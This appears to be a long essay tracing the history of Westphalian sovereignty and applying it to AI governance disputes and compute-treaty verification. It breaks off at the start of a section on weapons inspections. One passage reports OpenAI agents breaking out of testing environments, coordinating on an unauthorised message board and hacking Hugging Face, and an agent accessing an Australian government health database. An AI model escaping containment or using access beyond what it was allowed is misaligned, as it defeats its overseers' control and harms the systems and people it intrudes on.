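# Westphalian sovereignty and the international governance of AI

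## What is Westphalian sovereignty, and did it begin in 1648?

Westphalian sovereignty is the norm that no outside actor, whether a foreign ruler, church, court or international body, has authority within a state's territory. The name comes from the Peace of Westphalia, the two treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Diplomats, lawyers and scholars of international relations use the term as shorthand for a world of independent, legally equal states that stay out of one another's internal affairs.

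The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory", where authority means a right to command and not merely the power to compel. This authority is supreme both internally, over the people in the territory, and externally, against foreigners who might claim a say. Westphalian sovereignty is the external side. If a state changes course because a stronger neighbour has massed troops on the border, it has lost freedom of action, but nobody abroad has gained a right to give orders inside it.

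Textbooks date the norm to 1648, though the treaties themselves fit that account poorly. Philpott's *Religious Freedom and the Undoing of the Westphalian State* ranks the Peace of Westphalia with the American and French revolutions for its effect on political life, on the grounds that it began a system of states, each with a single supreme authority within its borders.

### What the treaties granted

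The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German and neighbouring territories under an elected emperor, had lost the war. The emperor made peace with Sweden at Osnabrück and with France at Münster. The textbook story relies on Article VIII of the Osnabrück treaty, which confirms that the German princes keep "all their ancient rights", forbids anyone to disturb them, and lets each prince make alliances with the others or with foreigners. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of primary sources, prints the article in English.

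That resembles a charter of independence only when read alone, because the same sentence forbids alliances against the emperor, the Empire, the public peace or the treaty, and preserves each prince's oath to the emperor. The right to make alliances was also not new. Protestant princes had allied with the king of France in 1552, as the American political scientist Stephen Krasner points out in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), and two of the larger principalities had made alliances with the Dutch around 1605. The princes' "territorial right" also fell short of sovereignty. Stirk describes it in *The Westphalian model and sovereign equality* (2012) as an evolving bundle of separate powers, and notes that a French proposal to add a reference to rights of sovereignty failed.

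The word "sovereignty" does appear in the Treaty of Münster, where the emperor cedes Metz, Toul and Verdun to the French crown, but there it describes a title to land passing from one ruler to another. According to a 2014 commentary from Oxford University Press, neither the treaties nor the related diplomatic papers mention state sovereignty as a principle of international organisation. Some clauses conflict with that principle. For example, Sweden took its German gains as fiefs of the Empire, which gave the Swedish queen a seat in the Imperial Diet, the Empire's assembly.

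The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 had let each prince choose the faith of his territory, but Article V of the Osnabrück treaty limited that power. Catholics and Lutherans who had worshipped freely in 1624 kept the right to do so, whatever their ruler's faith. Those who had not could still worship at home, attend public services nearby and send their children abroad to schools of their own faith. Rulers could not bar them from trades, inheritance or burial in churchyards. The emperor refused to extend this toleration to the lands he ruled directly. Straumann (2007), in *The Peace of Westphalia (1648) as a Secular Constitution*, reads the treaties as constitutional documents that imposed religious liberties on the Empire's members.

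Article XVII obliged every party to defend every article against anyone, "without distinction of religion", and to come to the injured side's aid if three years of peaceful efforts failed to settle a dispute. As parties, France and Sweden became guarantors of the Empire's internal settlement, including its constitutional provisions, as Duck of Minerva's *The Myth of Westphalia* stresses. The settlement was also permanent imperial law, which the Empire wrote into its constitution in 1654, according to the Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017). A French king thus had a legal ground for objecting to how a German prince treated his own subjects, which is close to the opposite of the norm now called Westphalian sovereignty.

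### How 1648 became a founding date

*Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (Osiander 2001) attributes the story that Westphalian sovereignty began in 1648 to a nineteenth- and twentieth-century "fixation on the concept of sovereignty". In the standard account, the Habsburg rulers of Austria and Spain sought dominion over all Christendom, and Denmark, Sweden, France, the Dutch and the German princes fought to save their independence. Osiander replies that none of the Habsburgs' enemies went to war in self-defence. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a revolt in Bohemia against a dangerously weak Habsburg crown. In 1619, rebel troops twice reached the suburbs of Vienna, and the electors, three of them Protestant, unanimously chose the Habsburg Ferdinand as emperor. The Danish king then intervened partly to secure north German bishoprics for his son, and Sweden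 and France later fought to strengthen their own positions.

According to Stirk, the link between 1648 and equal sovereign states became commonplace only in the late nineteenth century. Eighteenth-century writers who argued for the equality of states did not appeal to Westphalia. The link became almost undisputed after the international lawyer Leo Gross published an essay in 1948 for the peace's three-hundredth anniversary.

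*To Order the Minds of Scholars* (Schmidt 2011) traces the idea through a century of writing on international relations. Before the Second World War, some writers credited the peace with establishing state sovereignty. Others saw the start of an international community under law, and a few saw a forerunner of the League of Nations, because the 1648 guarantee resembled a promise of collective enforcement. The international lawyer Quincy Wright held the League reading in 1932 but by 1954 was crediting the same peace with the rule against intervention. Schmidt attributes the present meaning of "Westphalian system" to a 1969 essay by Richard Falk, another international lawyer, who contrasted a "Westphalia conception" of separate territorial states with the more cooperative order of the United Nations Charter. Falk called the label "convenient" and offered the conception as a model that might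 never have existed in practice. Later writers mostly used the label without this caution. Schmidt admits that a survey of this kind is inexact, but that inexactness would not easily account for the variety of the earlier readings.

Philpott, who also wrote the Stanford entry, still defends the 1648 date. He concedes in the entry that the treaties do not prescribe a system of sovereign states and that medieval leftovers persisted, but he bases his case on what happened afterwards. States became virtually the only bodies in Europe with substantive constitutional authority, as the Dutch and the Swiss gained uncontested independence and the Church lost the power to challenge rulers in worldly affairs. Wars over religion, which had been the most common form of intervention for 130 years, became very rare.

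The second of these changes, the possible decline in religious intervention, is the more impressive. But if the peace did reduce such intervention, it did so partly through a treaty, guaranteed by foreign powers, that limited what each prince could do to believers of another faith. Mutual non-interference developed alongside binding limits on domestic policy. The peace of 1648 may well mark a real change in European politics, but it cannot be the moment when states agreed that outsiders had no right to interfere within their borders.

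### From Vattel to the United Nations Charter

The principle of non-intervention emerged about a century after 1648. Krasner credits it to two eighteenth-century jurists, Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel. Wolff held that interfering in another nation's government violated its natural liberty, and Vattel's *The Law of Nations* (1758) brought the idea to many readers. In the nineteenth century the Latin American states championed it, because they were weak and had most to fear from foreign fleets and creditors. The United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s.

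The United Nations Charter of 1945 turned these ideas into treaty law. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Article 2(7) bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of any state, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Once the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, and a state cannot invoke domestic jurisdiction to prevent this. The five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto such a decision, so in practice the exception applies only to other states.

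Article 2(7) of the UN Charter restrains the United Nations. The corresponding rule between states is non-intervention, which forbids them to coerce one another in matters each has the right to decide for itself. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken this rule by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. Non-intervention is narrower than Westphalian sovereignty because it prohibits only coercion. A state that freely invites a foreign body to run its customs service has not been subject to intervention, but an outside actor now holds authority on its territory.

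### Four meanings of one word

Arguments about sovereignty often go wrong because the parties mean different things by it. Krasner separates four meanings. Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority over its own society and its ability to exercise that authority effectively. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, whether goods, money, people or diseases. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as a legal equal that can make treaties. The fourth is Westphalian sovereignty, which Krasner renamed "Vattelian" in 2001 because Vattel had much more to do with the idea than the Peace of Westphalia did.

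A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another. Zaire in the 1990s kept its international recognition although its government had little authority at home. Somalia in the same decade could not police its borders, but it kept its Westphalian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to shape its institutions. Communist Poland had embassies, treaties and a seat at the United Nations, but for a time its defence minister was a marshal of the Soviet army. Taiwan is nearly the reverse, since no foreign body governs it but most states do not recognise it.

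Philpott would drop interdependence sovereignty from the list because it concerns power, not rightful authority, but he praises the scheme as the most thorough any scholar has offered. In practice, the scheme helps identify which kind of sovereignty a complaint concerns. A government that cannot keep out smuggled goods and a government that must obey a foreign court may both say they have lost sovereignty, but no single remedy would help both.

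### Four ways of compromising the norm

Krasner also sorts breaches of the norm by whether the state agrees to the arrangement because it expects to gain or ends up worse off, and by whether each side's conduct depends on the other's.

| Mode | Does the state consent? | Does conduct depend on others? | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Yes | No | European Convention on Human Rights, 1953 |
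| Contract | Yes | Yes | Ottoman debt administration, 1881 |
| Coercion | Only under threat | Yes | Treaty of Berlin, 1878 |
| Imposition | It has no real choice | No | Polish Minorities Treaty, 1919 |

Under the European Convention, individuals could bring complaints against their own governments, and a court could issue rulings that bound national authorities. Belgium and Germany changed their detention practices as a result. The agreement was a convention because each member's duties held even if another member broke its own. The Ottoman Empire, by contrast, struck a bargain when it faced default, letting its creditors collect salt, tobacco and other revenues through a separate administration. By 1912 that administration had more than eight thousand employees.

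The other two cases concern the treatment of minorities. In 1878 the great powers made religious equality a condition of recognising Serbia, Montenegro and Romania. The new rulers disliked it, but they had some leverage and could hope to evade the terms later, so Krasner counts this as coercion. Poland's founders had less choice in 1919, because they would have had no state if they had refused to sign a treaty with the victors of the First World War. The treaty protected minorities in such detail that it ruled out elections on Saturdays, for the sake of Jewish voters. All these governments signed a document despite their different circumstances, so a signature shows little about consent unless one knows what would have followed a refusal.

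### Organized hypocrisy

From this record Krasner concludes that Westphalian sovereignty is a case of "organized hypocrisy", a phrase borrowed from a study of Swedish local politics. The norm is durable and everyone understands it, but rulers break it whenever they have sufficient reason. In *Sovereignty*, the book that set out the theory, Krasner (1999) argues that rulers mainly want to stay in power, so they put supporters at home ahead of international principles. Those principles also conflict with one another. In the Helsinki accords of 1975, for instance, the Western and Soviet blocs endorsed both non-intervention and human rights. No authority above states can settle which principle prevails, so the outcome usually depends on power and interest.

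The founding of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how closely a government's position on sovereignty can follow its interests. European governments, which expected to borrow from the Fund, defended their autonomy and resisted giving it supervisory powers. The United States, which expected to lend, was willing to override that autonomy. It also had the money, and in 1950 the Fund's directors accepted the principle of attaching conditions to loans.

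Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, objects that Krasner collected breaches without counting compliance. If we count every matter that each state has governed undisturbed in each year of its existence, from taxation to schooling, compliance with the norm may far outweigh violation. Krasner admits he picked cases in which breaches occurred, and proposes a fairer sample: the major peace settlements from Westphalia to Dayton, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995. All of them breached the norm, but victors use peace settlements to rearrange other people's institutions, so they are weak evidence about ordinary years.

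Philpott's deeper objection is constructivist, in that it treats shared ideas as part of what makes states the actors they are. On this view, the rules of sovereignty help create international politics rather than regulate something that already exists, because they settle which bodies count as states and what those states may claim. People can speak of a violation only because they already agree that the victim was entitled to something. Philpott compares international politics to a casual game of basketball, in which players foul constantly but still need the rules to know what a foul is. A norm that states often break can therefore still shape what they want, such as independence for a colony, and what they must justify.

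Krasner replies that breaking a rule of this sort should make the act unintelligible, as when a chess player moves a bishop straight ahead. But when a ruler lets foreign bondholders manage the treasury, people understand the act and need not conclude that the state has ceased to be sovereign. Whether opponents complain depends on what they expect to gain.

The two positions conflict less than their proponents suggest. Krasner has strong evidence of what rulers do when the norm works against their interests, but it does not explain why they keep returning to the norm or make excuses for breaking it. When Western governments pressed Moscow on human rights after Helsinki, the norm did not stop them, but it meant they had to argue that this was not interference, on the grounds that human rights were universally recognised.

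### Obligation and authority

Some governments go further and treat any binding treaty as a loss of sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, rejected that view in 1923. The case arose in March 1921, when Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it, but Germany pleaded its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The court ruled against Germany. The judges reasoned that a treaty may restrict how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but that the capacity to make such commitments is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty". Germany had little choice about this commitment, however, since it signed at Versailles as a defeated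 power under threat of renewed war.

The *Wimbledon* ruling concerns international legal sovereignty and does not settle how a given treaty affects Westphalian sovereignty. That depends on whether the state has accepted only an obligation or also an outside authority. In Krasner's view, a treaty that only commits a government to change a domestic policy leaves its autonomy intact, and so does a loan that the borrower only promises to repay. Renaissance bankers, for example, lent to kings at high interest and suffered frequent defaults, but put no officials in the royal treasury. Greece accepted outside authority after losing a war with Turkey in 1897. To obtain new loans, it agreed to binding arbitration of any dispute and gave a commission of the great powers absolute control over the customs of Piraeus and several state monopolies. By the *Wimbledon* judges' reasoning, Greece exercised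 its sovereignty in agreeing to this, but one member of its parliament said that the commission suspended the country's independence.

Many arrangements fall between the royal loan and the Greek commission. Several human rights treaties, for example, set up committees that can embarrass a government but not overrule it. These committees receive information from governments and can investigate alleged abuses only if the state concerned approves.

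## How do governments use sovereignty in disputes over AI rules?

Most international bodies that deal with AI have even less power than the human rights committees that can embarrass a government but not overrule it. The UN General Assembly created two of them in August 2025. *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (Pan, 2025), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a panel of 40 experts that assesses the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss policy and look for consensus. The panel presents yearly reports to the Dialogue, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, but it cannot enter a laboratory or order a government to act. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, nonetheless insisted that AI governance follow the principle of sovereignty.

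The Security Council is more powerful because it can bind states once it finds a threat to peace. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. If the Council accepted this reasoning, it could in principle act under Chapter VII, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto this.

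The experts and executives who briefed the Council asked for much less than that. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for states to assess frontier models. A state could accept most of these proposals without giving any outsider authority on its territory. Amodei's assessment systems might be an exception, depending on who runs them and what the assessors are allowed to see.

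### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the American position at an earlier Council debate in September 2025. NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" and said the way forward lay in the independence and sovereignty of nations. The following February, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told other governments that international efforts on AI were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". At the Council in September 2026, he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

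President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. His stated reason was largely economic. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, quotes him as refusing to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

These speeches combine an objection to foreign authority with an objection to slower growth, and only the first concerns Westphalian sovereignty. At present there is little foreign authority to object to. No UN body has authority over American AI companies, and the United States could veto any attempt by the Security Council to acquire it. Kratsios's warning about drift is easier to defend, because international bodies do gain powers over time. The IMF did so with loan conditions, although the United States pushed for those.

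Growth and rivalry would give the United States reasons to refuse limits on AI even if no foreign official ever entered an American data centre. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an admiring commentary, took from the 2025 speech that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". A government that wants a permanent lead would probably object to a treaty that froze the present balance or let China catch up, no matter how carefully the drafters protected its autonomy.

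The United States has been less absolute in practice. In his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump announced an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. A year later, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, a deal that the Center on International Cooperation calls narrow. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

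The dealings with China do not show hypocrisy. A sincere defender of Westphalian sovereignty can talk to a rival and exchange accident reports, since each government keeps full authority at home. Such a defender could even sign a treaty limiting AI, as long as no outside body had the power to interpret or enforce it.

The biological weapons proposal is harder to reconcile with the speeches. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectorate since it took effect in 1975. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added one, partly because visits might expose defence and commercial secrets. The 2025 plan would use AI to check compliance and would not regulate AI itself. But unless the system relied only on information that governments already release, it would also give outsiders some way to examine American laboratories. If the United States accepted that, it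 would be consenting to a form of outside scrutiny that it has condemned for AI. If it exempted itself and pressed others to accept, it would be applying the norm of sovereignty selectively, which Krasner calls organized hypocrisy. Trump's announcement did not make clear which it would do.

### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China also appeals to sovereignty, but in support of the United Nations. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China (2025) later submitted its text to a UN commission on science and technology. The initiative calls on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they serve, and opposes the use of AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. It also objects to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains, a complaint that fits American export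 controls on advanced chips. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

Wanting sovereignty is compatible with wanting an international institution. The UN Charter rests on sovereign equality, and every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. If a body built on that principle could only make recommendations, majority decisions that China disliked would not bind it, and China would still have a large and often friendly audience.

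In July 2026 China went further and founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

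Official descriptions of WAICO suggest something closer to a development agency than the regulator implied by its name and treaty. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and governance and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the financial news outlet Yicai, cites the state broadcaster CCTV in reporting that the agreement covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership. WAICO's first priority will be helping countries build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage open-source projects and support the UN's role in governance.

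The same report describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation whose members respect sovereign equality. According to the report, members remain free to work with third parties, and joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some, but neither the ministry nor Yicai mentions any constraints or any power to inspect members, punish them or bind them against their will. Based on these descriptions, a state that joins WAICO uses its international legal sovereignty to make a treaty and gives up almost no Westphalian sovereignty.

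Governments have had little reason to hesitate about joining the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing it on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month.

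WAICO is equally consistent with a sincere belief in sovereignty and with self-interest. A government that believed in sovereignty would design this sort of organisation, but China also gains a headquarters, a circle of partners and possibly customers for its AI companies. The two motives would lead China to act differently only if it faced a rule that served its interests but gave outsiders authority in China, or one that protected other states' autonomy but significantly harmed China's interests. WAICO, as its founders describe it, involves neither kind of rule.

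### Governments that want binding rules

Shortly before the 2026 General Assembly, over twenty national leaders, most of them from Europe, called for binding rules to make advanced AI safer. Roytburg reports that neither the United States nor China supported the call. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The effect on Westphalian sovereignty would depend mostly on who carried out the checks, because a foreign inspector with a right of entry would raise a problem that a British auditor examining a British company under British law would not.

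This division supports Krasner's view that interests decide when rulers defend the norm. The states with the strongest AI industries declined to endorse binding measures, while many of the states asking for them have few frontier developers, so the rules would mainly affect foreign companies. The sides were nearly reversed at the founding of the IMF, when Europeans defended their autonomy against American lenders. If either side were applying a fixed principle about outside authority, we would not expect it to change its stance when its bargaining position changed.

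Europe has also changed in the intervening eighty years, which weakens the comparison. European Union members now live under laws they may have voted against and a court that can overrule them, so their governments may well find binding rules less alarming than the US government does. A sincere difference of principle could therefore explain some of the gap between European and American positions, but it less easily explains how the American position has changed since the 1940s.

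### AI sovereignty

Many governments that talk about sovereignty and AI are worried about depending on a few foreign companies, rather than about inspectors or UN votes. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for increasing a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI infrastructure and its use, short of complete self-sufficiency. The motives include national security, economic competitiveness and the wish for models that work well in local languages. President Emmanuel Macron's call for France and others to avoid dependence on the great powers is an example of this concern.

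A country can gain AI sovereignty while giving up some Westphalian sovereignty, for example by building its own chips and models and then admitting international inspectors. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on a rented American model has little AI sovereignty, but its Westphalian sovereignty is intact as long as no foreigner has a right to give orders there.

American officials use the word in both senses. Kratsios rejected global governance in the name of self-determination, and also urged his audience in India to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by adopting the best technology available, which in practice meant American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says countries should aim for "strategic autonomy" rather than full self-sufficiency, building on American technology while keeping sensitive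 data within their borders. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that this autonomy is limited. Partners decide how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use, but the underlying advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control.

Buying foreign chips does not breach Westphalian sovereignty, any more than borrowing from Renaissance bankers did. It does if the supplier keeps a right to decide what the buyer may run, or to switch it off. If the buyer agreed to this freely and is better off, Krasner would class the arrangement as a contract, like the Ottoman debt administration. But a government that sells such arrangements abroad while denouncing outside control at home applies the norm unevenly, as Krasner's theory predicts a powerful supplier will.

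If many countries pursued AI sovereignty, international agreement could become harder. Each new national programme adds a government whose consent matters, a domestic industry that will lobby against limits, and more data centres for any future treaty to cover. Governments that have spent heavily to escape dependence may also suspect that a limit on AI is meant to keep them dependent.

Some argue that states with no AI of their own have little to bargain with and little reason to uphold rules that others wrote. Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai, saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". A country with its own engineers and data centres can judge whether a proposed rule makes sense, and has something to lose if AI goes wrong.

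Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different investments. Only a few states could plausibly train frontier models, and each additional state that did so would complicate an agreement to limit those models. Most strategies on the Brookings spectrum are more modest, such as local data storage, models adapted to national languages, or a choice between suppliers. These give a country expertise and a stake in the outcome without adding another competitor at the frontier.

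### Companies and agents that cross borders

In all these disputes, governments assume that states are the actors that matter. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued that this assumption was failing. They wrote that technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they build, and that AI would extend it. They wanted companies to take part in negotiations over AI rules, because governments negotiating alone would leave out the people who control the systems.

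Events in 2026 strengthened the argument. The UN panel described how a group of autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then, on the day of the Security Council meeting in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation recounts both incidents.

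The Australian case does not fit the usual legal categories well. An outside actor had reached into a government system, but nobody had claimed authority over Australia, so its Westphalian sovereignty was untouched. A breach of the rule of non-intervention requires coercion by a foreign state, and there was no sign of that. Australia lost control over what crosses its border, which Krasner calls interdependence sovereignty, and treaties that only keep foreign officials out do not restore it.

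Yet a company answerable to a government built the agent, which ran on computers in some state's territory. Data centre owners need that state's electricity, permits and courts. American officials are confident of their authority over AI companies. Trump said his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, and Roytburg notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a contest over sovereignty between a private firm and a government. Anthropic has considerable influence, but only the government can make law. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic themselves went to the Security Council to ask governments for common standards.

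However, the state that suffers the harm may not have jurisdiction over the company. Australia can apply its own law to an intrusion into its database, but it needs American consent to send officials into an American data centre to investigate. International law partly addresses this problem. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Applied to AI, that duty would let Australia ask what the United States knew about the risk and what it did to prevent it. The duty would be much harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, since copies may run in dozens of countries without their governments' knowledge.

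## Would checking a limit on AI computing violate sovereignty?

Australia would need American consent to send officials into an American data centre, and the United States could give that consent in advance by joining a treaty. Most proposed treaties of this kind would limit or monitor compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The parties would also need verification, meaning ways to check each other's compliance. Verification methods differ in intrusiveness, or how much access they give outsiders to a state's sites, equipment and information.

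Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted the articles of a compute treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Some existing models already exceed the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

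Governments would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which the ban begins. A cluster of 100,000 would reach that level in under three hours. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

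### From satellites to chips

The least intrusive method is for each state to use its own satellites and intelligence services. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and its substations and waste heat are visible from above. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centres as small as 10,000 chips. Satellites are much less useful for finding centres with 1,000 chips, and their images do not show what the chips are computing. States do not need permission to observe each other from orbit. But the draft's list of permitted intelligence methods also includes cyber operations, and breaking into a ministry's network is harder to reconcile with territorial authority than photographing a building from orbit.

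Declarations would reveal more, since each party would have 120 days to register the location, number and type of its chips and how they connect to one another, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. A state can leave things out, however. Sales records help to expose omissions, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because small centres can train a model together and few companies make the chips. The register also comes with some outside authority, since under the draft a government would need the technical body's approval to move AI chips between two of its own cities.

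Visits let inspectors count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras. Inspectors can tell at once whether a suspicious building is a data centre, but counting the chips does not show how they have been used. If a party suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The draft caps these inspections at 20 a year in each country and lets the host approve the inspectors. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own territory, but countries without a seat, such as France or India, cannot.

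The parties would have to monitor workloads to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe one approach, called compute accounting, in which a data centre logs its chips' activities, outsiders check the log, and the operator shows that too little unexplained time remains for a violation. By the draft's figures, a banned run takes about 11,700 chip-days, and a centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 3.65 million chip-days a year. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 99.6 percent of that chip time to rule out even one violation. Inspectors could measure power use and re-run a sample of the declared work, but re-running requires a computing facility that both sides trust.

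A cruder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections can obstruct training while still allowing finished models to run, and nobody has to read the operator's code. However, this does not help if the parties also need to know what a finished model is being used for. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do enough AI research to make this a pressing problem, but newer models have made that judgement out of date.

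The draft requires more than observation for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer must give the technical body supervised access to all training code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. A laboratory in Paris would need American and Chinese permission to begin, a clear case of outside authority within a state's territory.

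Finally, the chips, or devices attached to them, could report where the chips are and what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) predicts that built-in features will eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a government may not trust a chip that a rival's companies designed. The technology is also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. The draft therefore starts with human inspectors.

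Checks would probably become more intrusive over time. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the registration threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one chip after three years, to keep the same assurance. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into more efficient AI, but then someone has to verify the research ban. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with scientists and, in high-risk organisations, resident auditors from the United States and China.

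### Inspectors and off switches

An inspector needs the host government's permission to enter. A government that refuses may be in breach of the treaty and may face sanctions, but it still makes the decision. It loses that decision if outsiders can disable a chip, because they can then enforce their judgement inside the country without the cooperation of anyone there. The host also in effect renews its consent to inspections at every visit, but consents to a chip that can be disabled only once, when the hardware is installed.

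The draft lets the Executive Council shut down chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. Since the Council needs consensus, neither the United States nor China could lose its chips without voting for it. Scher and colleagues also discuss a stronger option that would let each of these two countries permanently shut off the other's clusters. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make abuse less likely, but an outvoted state would still lose control of machines on its own soil.

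A government that agrees to such a switch is exercising its sovereignty, by the reasoning of the *Wimbledon* judges. But the arrangement would be more like the foreign commission that controlled Greek customs than like an ordinary promise to limit training.

### What states have already accepted

Governments have admitted weapons inspectors for decades, on terms that vary considerably.

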